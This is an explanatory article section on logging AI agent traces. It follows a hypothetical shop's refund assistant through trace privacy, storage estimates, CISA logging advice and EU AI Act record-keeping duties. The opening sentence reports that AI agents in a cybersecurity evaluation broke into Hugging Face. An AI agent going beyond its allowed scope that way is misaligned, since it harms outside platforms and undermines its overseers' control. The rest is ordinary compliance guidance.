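In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated afterwards. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA included collecting, retaining and analyzing evidence among their ten practices for such incidents.

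### Privacy and storage

A complete trace of a refund may contain the customer's name, address, complaint and photo. It may also contain text from other customers' emails if the search returned them. Everyone who can read the traces, including an outside company that stores them for the shop, can read all of this.

Holloran advises developers to keep prompts out of traces by default, as do the OpenTelemetry conventions. But the shop can't find some failures without the messages. The coffee machine refund, for example, looks normal without the customer's words. A compromise is to store the messages separately, let fewer people read them, delete them sooner, and put only a reference to them in the main trace. Once they are deleted, the shop will still know what it paid and under which rules, but it may no longer be able to find out why it paid.

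Wang recommends settling several questions before turning on message recording, including what to filter out, where the data may go, how long to keep it and who may read it.

Records of refund claims take little storage. Suppose the model runs eight times per claim, and its context starts at 6,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 each time. Saving the full context every time takes 76,000 tokens, or about 300 kilobytes of text. For 600 claims a month, that is 180 megabytes, less than a few minutes of video on many phones. Long tasks need far more storage because each new record repeats everything before it. If the context grew at the same rate for 1,000 steps and nothing was removed, one run would take about 2 gigabytes. Saving only the new text at each step would reduce that to about 4 megabytes, but the software would then have to reassemble the context for a replay.

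Keeping a lot of data doesn't make it usable. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) sums up the US agency's advice to federal agencies in a question: "when an attack hits, can you actually use the logs?" The shop can test this by picking an old refund at random and asking an employee who didn't build the assistant to explain it from the trace. If explaining one refund takes two days, the shop will struggle to investigate a night of wrong ones.

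### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including many that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The provider and the organization that uses the system must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise (Articles 19 and 26).

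The Act doesn't specify most of what logs must contain. It lists fields only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Their logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A company with another kind of high-risk agent has to decide whether to record a tool's version or a passage's source.

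These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Older guides may give only the 2026 date, so a company should check the amended text for the date that applies to its kind of system.

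The refund assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, so these articles would not require the shop to keep logs. But if the shop has customers in the EU, data-protection law applies to the personal data in any traces it keeps. The shop would need a reason for storing each customer's messages and a date for deleting them.
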